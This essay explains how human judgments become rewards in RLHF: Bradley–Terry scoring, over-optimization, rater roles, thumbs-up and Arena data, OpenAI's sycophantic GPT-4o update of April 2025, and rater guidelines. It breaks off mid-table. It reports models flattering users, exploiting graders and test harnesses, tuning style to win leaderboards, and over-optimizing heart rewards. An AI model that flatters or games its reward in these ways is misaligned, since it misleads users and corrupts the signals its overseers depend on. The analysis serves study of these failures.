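# Which human judgments should train reward models: user approval, expert opinion, and the effect of fatigue

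## How a rater's judgment becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not particularly incline it towards helpful answers over bad ones that read just as fluently. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then use RLHF. They ask people to compare answers the model has written, fit a second model to those comparisons, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

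A person who makes such comparisons is a rater, each recorded judgment is a label, and the second model is the reward model. People disagree about whether labels should record what users like, what the developer's guidelines require, what someone trained in the subject thinks, or what a person would conclude after an hour with the sources. The training process is the same in every case, and nothing in it distinguishes one kind of label from another.

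### Two answers, one label

Suppose someone with a bad back asks a chat model whether she can take ibuprofen and naproxen together, and the model writes two answers. Answer A confidently says that she can, that the two work well together, and that the pain should ease within the hour if she takes both with food. Answer B tentatively advises against it, because both drugs belong to the same class and combining them mainly adds to the risk of stomach bleeding, and says a pharmacist could probably suggest something better. A rater reads both answers and picks one, and that choice is the label.

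In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting choices: people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. He adds that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) asked raters to pick the best of four texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, had them rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Anthropic's early raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie, but the training kept only which answer had won. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book, Meta tried to preserve the strength of the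 preference when it trained Llama 2, but gave this up for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. So in the usual set-up, one rater's view that A is slightly nicer counts as much as another's view that A is dangerous.

### From labels to scores

The reward model has to turn these votes into a number for each answer. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

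$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Solving for the gap gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2.

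In practice, the reward model is a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. For each label, training lowers the loss $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. A label for A raises the gap between A's reward and B's in proportion to $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the model's current estimate of the probability that A wins, and a label for B lowers it in proportion to $\hat p$. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, these changes balance when $0.7(1-\hat p) = 0.3\hat p$, which gives $\hat p = 0.7$.

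But real datasets rarely have a hundred labels on the same pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask why a formula built for matching players in games should work when only a few answers are ever compared with each other. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. The reward model generalizes from the comparisons it has, scoring an answer no rater has seen by its resemblance to answers that won or lost elsewhere. That resemblance can be in the facts or in the length, layout and tone.

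### Training against the score

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The chat model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of that field) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have usually added a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

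where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model before this stage. The drift term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\ln \pi(y|x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the policy writes. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start costs about $4.6\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues already had this penalty in 2019. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts, they chose a target amount of drift and let a controller raise or lower $\beta$ to hit it; later developers mostly fixed $\beta$ at a small value.

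A weak penalty (a small $\beta$) tends to turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in what users see. The policy that maximizes the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gave two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 0.85, as before. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the preferred answer 70% of the time, the same share as among the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum.

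A weak penalty brings a second danger, since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters and a policy can learn to score well for bad reasons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimized answers against a proxy and watched the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When the method was simply to draw $n$ answers and keep the best by proxy score, the gold score followed

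$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the size of the proxy, so the peak lies at $d = a/2b$ and everything after it is loss. Larger proxies and more labels postponed or softened the fall. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The drift penalty did less than its popularity might suggest: in their set-up it worked like stopping the training early, with no better gold score for a given amount of drift (they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings).

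This is over-optimization, which Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimized model improves at the proxy, even on new examples, but gets worse at what the proxy was meant to measure.

The gold model's labels had no accidental errors or inconsistencies, so the decline that Gao and colleagues saw came from the proxies' imperfect approximation of the gold model. Training on human labels adds the raters' own errors.

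### Why the kind of error matters

In the painkiller example, answer A is more pleasant to receive because it is clear and reassuring and lets the user do what she already had in mind. If raters like it better, it has their approval. Quality doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, and answer B has more of it because it is correct and following it does less harm. A rater who knows the two drugs will probably choose B, but other raters can judge little beyond how the answers are written. Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the cost of accuracy, test how often approval and quality differ in practice.

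Labels can miss quality in two ways, and buying more of them cures only one.

Suppose that for another pair, 80% of attentive raters prefer the better answer, but 20% of the labels are reversed at random, as misclicks or fatigue might do. The better answer keeps $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the labels and gains $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ from reversed votes for the other answer, for a total of 68%. The score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but keeps the same sign. The standard error of that 68% is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1.5 with 1,000, so the better answer is soon clearly ahead. However, even if every attentive rater preferred the same answer, the random reversals would limit its share to 80%, so the score gap between a good answer and a disastrous one is much too small.

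Gao and colleagues give a simple version of the same point for the optimization step. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then recovers only the fraction $\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$ of the apparent gain, which is half when the variances are equal. But the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. This kind of noise therefore cannot produce the fall in true reward they observed, and they conclude that something else must have caused it.

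Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach a compatible result by studying the amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted drift, even when the labels are noisy. Leaving constants aside, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 22%. Their proof requires noise to be independent across labels and measures gains by the same reward that generated the labels, so it doesn't address errors that raters share.

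Suppose correctness is worth 1.0 point to the raters and favours answer B, while a confident tone is worth 1.4 points and favours answer A. The net gap is 0.4 in A's favour, and $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$ is about 0.60, so the wrong answer wins about 60% of comparisons. Increasing the number of labels from a hundred to ten thousand reduces the standard error of that figure from about 5 percentage points to about half a point, but the wrong answer still ranks first. Training then makes the error more frequent. If the two answers are equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a gap of 0.4 leads the model to give the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

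The figures 1.0 and 1.4 are invented, but the direction has some support. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of the field, cites work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident-sounding answers and long ones, and weighted style above content. These findings are about reward models, which can learn spurious patterns that no rater intended. If tired raters all fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, the errors caused by fatigue also become systematic instead of random.

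The synthetic experiments cannot detect a shared bias. If Gao's gold model had given confident mistakes high scores, a model that learned to make them would have appeared to improve.

### What the rater is there for

Whether a rater's preference for confident answers is an error depends on the rater's role. If the developer wanted to know which answer people would rather receive, the labels provide that information. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters that developers often leave unstated.

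A rater's label can serve as extension, evidence or authority. As extension, it applies the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, and the developer may overrule any label it disagrees with. As evidence, it is a reason to believe something about the world, such as whether the advice on the drugs is true, or about a community, such as whether people there find a joke offensive. A developer who ignores it is ignoring information. Under authority, raters settle the matter because of who they are. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". In his view, no single rater has such standing, but a random and representative group might, provided that the developer has agreed to let it decide.

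| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the developer's own labels; agreement between raters | One verdict per pair; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | One verdict per question is usually enough |
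| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks fits | Keep the percentages, since the split is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks fits | A question of fairness; majority rule is the usual default |

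Coyne classes the approach of Ouyang and colleagues as extension, because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and they screened candidate raters for agreement with their labels. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence.

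A developer that drops panel members who disagree with it can no longer claim that the panel is representative. Vague instructions cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. If raters hear only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will guess at company policy and others will follow their own conscience. Coyne suspects that this explains part of the low agreement that researchers report.

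Researchers report agreement between raters in three main ways. Kappa divides the agreement raters reach beyond chance by the most they could reach beyond chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with missing labels and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and is the share of their total variation that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from error.

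The correction for chance can matter a lot. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, their kappa is 0.6. If they instead mark single answers as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90%, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

None of these measures detects a shared bias. If a confident tone were worth 4 points instead of 1.4 in the painkiller example, 95% of labels would go to the wrong answer, and two raters picked at random would agree about 91% of the time. So agreement is a weaker check on evidence about facts than Coyne's scheme suggests. It shows that raters are responding to something in common, but finding out what that is takes further work.

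Coyne proposes that developers stop asking raters for one overall verdict and instead use different raters and labels for each kind of question. Medication advice calls for evidence about a fact, offensiveness for evidence about a community, and political controversy for raters with authority, while tone is largely for the developer to decide. Separate labels would at least keep the 1.4 points for tone apart from the 1.0 for correctness. Coyne concedes that someone must still decide how much tone should count against correctness, but he answers that a single reward already contains such a weighting implicitly.

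### Where human labels enter in 2026

Human labels now supply only part of the reward. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. Where a program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code, the result of that check is the reward. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, although he notes that models learn to exploit the graders and test harnesses. The drift penalty has become less common, as has the reward model. Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, omit the penalty.

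Other language models do much of the remaining judging. In AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a human rater. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write the principles and the model applies them. Models can also score answers point by point using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Gehrmann notes that Google's account of Gemini 2.5 mentions rubric scoring alongside learned reward models. He adds that in many cases existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality human labels still improve them. Ordinary users also still contribute judgments. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT in the reward for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered people.

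Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing the behaviour it intends, but outsiders cannot check whether the labels followed the raters' instructions or whether the trained model follows the labels.

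## The case for training on what users approve

Someone asks a chat model to draft a note to a colleague whose father has died. She knows how close she is to the colleague, whether the colleague is religious, and how she herself usually writes. She can use all of this to choose between two drafts, while a paid rater would have to guess it. Cai and Li (2025) base their case in *Users as Annotators* on this advantage. They argue that people are the best experts on answers to their own questions, and that hired raters may not know the subjects users ask about.

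The responses she is choosing between differ mostly in tone, so it would be strange to treat tone's influence on her label as an error. The same is true of factual questions, though to a lesser degree. In the painkiller example, a confident wrong answer beat a correct one, but a correct answer so hedged and confusing that she gave up halfway would also have failed her.

Users also provide far more judgments than any hired panel. ChatGPT showed its users pairs of competing answers millions of times a day, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) add that hired raters are only stand-ins for users. Raters follow guidelines written by researchers, and their priorities may differ from those of the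 people who use the product.

A company that overrides its users' choices should also give them a reason. It may well have a good one, such as that the answer they like is false or endangers someone else. But a preference among its staff for another style is a poor reason. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to the older GPT-4o. Platformer judged the new models clearly superior at coding and creative writing, but the switch set off a large backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told him that the bonds people had formed with the old model were "a measure of success". Others would call those bonds the problem, and users' clicks alone can't show who is right.

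### Who may decide contested matters

The arguments so far depend on users being well informed about their own needs. Another argument is that the public has a right to decide some questions, however well informed it is. There is no factual answer to how blunt a chat model should be about religion, or how much risk it should let an adult take, and a developer's employees have no obvious claim to overrule everyone else on such questions.

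Coyne grants raters this authority only as a representative group and with the developer's consent. He draws on philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over a developer that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne answers that governments create independent agencies and then let them work without interference, and a developer could do the same.

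This argument supports using a recruited, representative panel with a stated mandate, which might include people who have never used a chat model. It gives weaker support to thumbs-up data, because the people who click are not a random sample of users, let alone of the public. At Meta, users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. And if a developer can change the weight of those clicks whenever it likes, it has not agreed to let anyone else decide.

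### How developers collect approval

Users show approval mainly by reacting to a single answer with a thumb or an emoji, or by choosing between two answers side by side. The side-by-side vote fits the Bradley–Terry model directly, but a reaction to a single answer doesn't, because there is no rejected answer to compare it with.

Han and colleagues worked with single reactions. They took a million messages from Meta's chatbot, with hearts over-represented so that they made up 10% of the data, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because hearts went with loyalty. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. (These are correlations, and people who already like a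 product both click hearts and come back.)

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, so a reward model can predict approval from unscreened users. But this one was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a pleasant conversation.

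Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, whereas frustration is an obvious reason to click thumbs-down. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, who thinks it is important, and understudied, whether the person who labels the answers is the person who wrote the prompt. When they are the same person, Schulman says, sycophancy is likely. Such a user has the advantage Cai and Li describe, because she knows what she meant by her question, but she would also like to hear that she is right.

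Cai and Li are more worried about carelessness. Nobody pays users to read both answers, and a developer can't slip test questions into their private conversations. Their remedy is to let two models of different strength write the two answers. Suppose attentive people prefer model A to model B a fraction $\mu$ of the time. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, then picks A with probability

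$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A in about 37 votes out of 50. A user with $\eta = 0.2$ picks it in about 27, close to the 25 expected from random choice. The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and uses it to estimate each user's $\eta$ from the votes. It then revises the guess using those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The developer then drops the users who appear least attentive, without having to read any of the answers.

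Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. They dropped the lowest fifth and trained a language model directly on the remaining labels. Compared with training on all the labels, this raised the model's win rate against the untrained model in four set-ups, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73%, and 67% to 68%. Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both answers, because careful and careless users then look alike.

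The experiment had no human participants. A reward model supplied the "attentive" choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known standard from votes with random errors mixed in, but real users have no such known standard. If a user consistently preferred the weaker model's terser answers, she would appear to be choosing at random, and the method would discard her labels. It would treat a user who reads closely and always rewards flattery as attentive, provided the stronger model flatters more. In its simplest form, the method also needs to know $\mu$ in advance. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, which would again make expert opinion the standard for judging users.

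### What the votes on Chatbot Arena reward

The best-known collection of side-by-side votes comes from Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a public website that ranks chat models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. By October 2024 it had collected just over two million votes. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, giving one score to each chat model rather than to each answer.

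Its operators noticed that some small models ranked oddly high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added terms for style to the fit. With length alone, the log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's become

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ the effect of length, which the fit estimates from the votes along with everything else. Dividing by the total length makes the gap relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word-pieces) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. If long answers win more often than their models'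 other results would predict, the fit credits those extra wins to length and takes them away from the model.

In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models from 2024, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

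So voters do reward style, but it isn't clear how much of that reward is a mistake. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a worked explanation is both longer and better than a bare result, and correcting for length may remove some of the credit it deserves. But the correction covers only what a program can easily count, so it doesn't remove the effect of a confident tone or a compliment to the user. The uncorrected ranking is arguably the right one for someone who wants to know which model people would rather use.

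Careless votes are a separate problem. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 published Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced some with random ones, and recomputed the ranking. They tracked three models. With 10% random votes, one fell from 36th to 41st place, another climbed from 39th to 34th, and the third did not move. When they instead rigged 10% of the votes in a model's favor, as a dishonest developer might, each of the three climbed at least four places.

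The random votes probably changed the rankings because there was too little data for each model. Random error mostly shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order, but with 64 models, an average model appears in only about 1,700 of the 55,000 comparisons, and models in the middle of the table are often nearly equal. More votes would reduce this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained no reward model on the corrupted votes, so their result concerns leaderboards and is only indirect evidence about training. No one knows what share of real votes is careless.

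Filtering votes by agreement would not identify the careless ones, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time and separate marks for things like reasoning and writing style. The highest kappa was about 0.27, and several were below zero. Zhao and colleagues still see some value in such votes, since an even split on a question suggests that the two models handle it about equally well.

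Surge AI takes a much harsher view. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge also points to a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard, which responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

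Surge sells rating work to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that free votes are bad, and it judged the votes itself. It does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. If every vote names a winner, random votes would disagree with Surge half the time, so a disagreement rate of 52% would mean that Arena votes contain no information about quality as Surge judges it. That is hard to believe of a fair sample, but a sample of suspicious-looking votes, or of open questions like the ones that divided the students, could easily produce such a rate. The two examples are good evidence that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but the percentage is weak evidence of how often they do.

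### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Arena voters had rated GPT-4o highly, and OpenAI had trained it on similar votes. People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on these votes improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on the Arena. The number of daily users also jumped. Some employees warned that relying too much on the votes could make the model unsafe.

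OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company prepared in the spring of 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

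In review, the update generally did well on the standard tests, which run without users. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, where a small share of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI released the update based on the positive test results, despite the testers' unease.

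OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give hands-on testers more say, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments did not include ending training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

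### Approval itself or too much of it

OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, and mainly blames the way they combined with other changes to weaken a reward that had kept them in check. Lambert similarly reads the episode as over-optimization, in which training on several rewards increases the one that is easiest to increase, and he thinks the thumbs reward was probably easy. He wonders whether the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

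This explanation does not easily account for the A/B tests, which also favoured the update even though they measured users' reactions directly, without a reward model or its weights. A smaller weight on thumbs in training might have produced a better model, but it would not have made the tests better at detecting a bad one. In its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

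A defender of approval can reply that the complaints, which were loud and came within days, also came from users. On this view, users' clicks were a poor guide, but their considered opinion worked rather well. That may be right, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the people who had liked the model changed their minds or different people complained.

We can't tell from the episode how much the weight mattered, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of their effects. Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the weight's effect. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and released all three to randomly chosen users.

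| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The table includes "bye" because the model learned to say goodbye. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, presumably because people were thanking the chatbot at the end of a conversation. The model trained with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts.

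The gains look smaller in absolute terms. Out of 100,000 messages, about 100 received a heart at baseline, 110 at the lower weight and 128 at the higher. Helpfulness here is a score based on hired raters' labels, so someone who distrusts those raters may not mind the 16% loss in helpfulness. But probably few people, even among those who favor training on approval, would call the goodbyes an improvement.

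In this experiment, the hearts determined how the model's behavior changed, and the weight determined how much. A weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the goodbyes, although the researchers saw no repetitive farewells at that level and thought the balance was healthy. For later work, they suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. Approval could then no longer compensate for a bad answer.

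### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI still trains on its users' votes, though it told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. But in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 was ahead on the Arena, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that made improving ChatGPT the priority, through "better use of user signals". He said that OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of the Arena ranking. A spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that this lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. By then, families of some users who had died by suicide or become delusional had sued, accusing OpenAI of putting engagement before safety with GPT-4o. OpenAI says it is still unclear how much of a causal role AI plays in such cases.

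Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI has since permanently retired GPT-4o, despite protests from a small group of devoted users. According to Fortune (2026), the company considered these users' liking for the old model's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth themselves. Such settings accommodate a user's taste without training everyone's model on it, but they don't help users who would choose to have the model agree with them.

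## The case for raters who apply the developer's guidelines

A developer that doesn't want its model to flatter people can write a rule that flattery counts against an answer, and pay raters to apply it whether or not they enjoy flattery themselves. Coyne calls this job "extension". The rater works like an examiner who grades essays by a marking scheme, even if she finds one essay more charming than another.

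The best argument for having raters apply the developer's guidelines is that the developer can correct mistakes. If a rater breaks a written rule, a reviewer can show her the rule and change the label. If many raters break it in the same way, the rule is probably unclear and the developer can rewrite it. A user's thumbs-up on a bad answer can't be corrected this way, because she did like the answer. The reward model also learns one standard instead of an average of many people's tastes.

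Written guidelines also make it easier to hold the developer responsible for what raters reward. When a model learns to flatter people because they clicked on flattery, the company can say it gave users what they wanted. A company that told its raters to prefer flattering answers would have to defend that instruction to anyone who read it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI screened them. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts out of 7, and asked for which topics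 and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. They looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but used their own judgment to make the final choice.

A threshold of 75% sounds low for people whose job is to reproduce someone else's view. But researchers don't reproduce their own view very reliably either. In an earlier project on summaries, they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Suppose every pair has a right answer under the standard, and each person finds it independently with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

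$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.73 when $p$ is about 0.84. Even a candidate who applied the standard perfectly would agree with such a researcher only 84% of the time, so the threshold asked about as much of candidates as the researchers could have asked of each other.

When raters labelled the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues had put off deciding when the model should refuse a request. For the final evaluation, they reversed the order because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters could then favour a less truthful or more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, the lapse was slight, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The reward model therefore learned a standard that its designers did not consider the right one, and readers can see the mismatch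 because the researchers wrote down both versions.

OpenAI screened the raters who produced the training labels, largely for alertness to offensive text. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening can't explain the raters' consistency.

There is better evidence that the labels reflected judgments the raters shared. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. A reward model could predict a new rater's choice nearly as well as another rater could.

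Anthropic, by contrast, left "helpful" and "harmful" largely to its raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes its researchers' hope that a large, varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller set checked more carefully. They read what the most prolific raters had written to the model and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that they would also judge answers well. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the raters', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

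Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance agreement, Anthropic's 63% is about 0.26 and OpenAI's 72.6% is about 0.45, ignoring ties. The guidelines may explain some of that gap, but Anthropic compared raters with researchers, OpenAI compared raters with each other, and the conversations were different.

Anthropic's researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and detailed instructions for one task warned that the model invents websites, with a fake pet-care address as an example. Yet raters often preferred answers containing dead links, which they could have discovered with one click. Many raters ignored the instructions and nobody was removing raters for bad labels, so the episode is as much evidence about enforcement as about letting people define their own terms.

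### The rules Nvidia gave its raters

Nvidia has published its labels and the instructions its raters followed. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers using marked examples and a written definition of every point on every scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair, chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and wrote down their reasons. They could reject both answers if neither was good, but could not declare a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revised the rules and applied them to about 40,000 pairs.

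| Matter | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of importance | Following instructions, correctness, formatting, clarity | Overall helpfulness, correctness (including following instructions), clarity (including formatting) |
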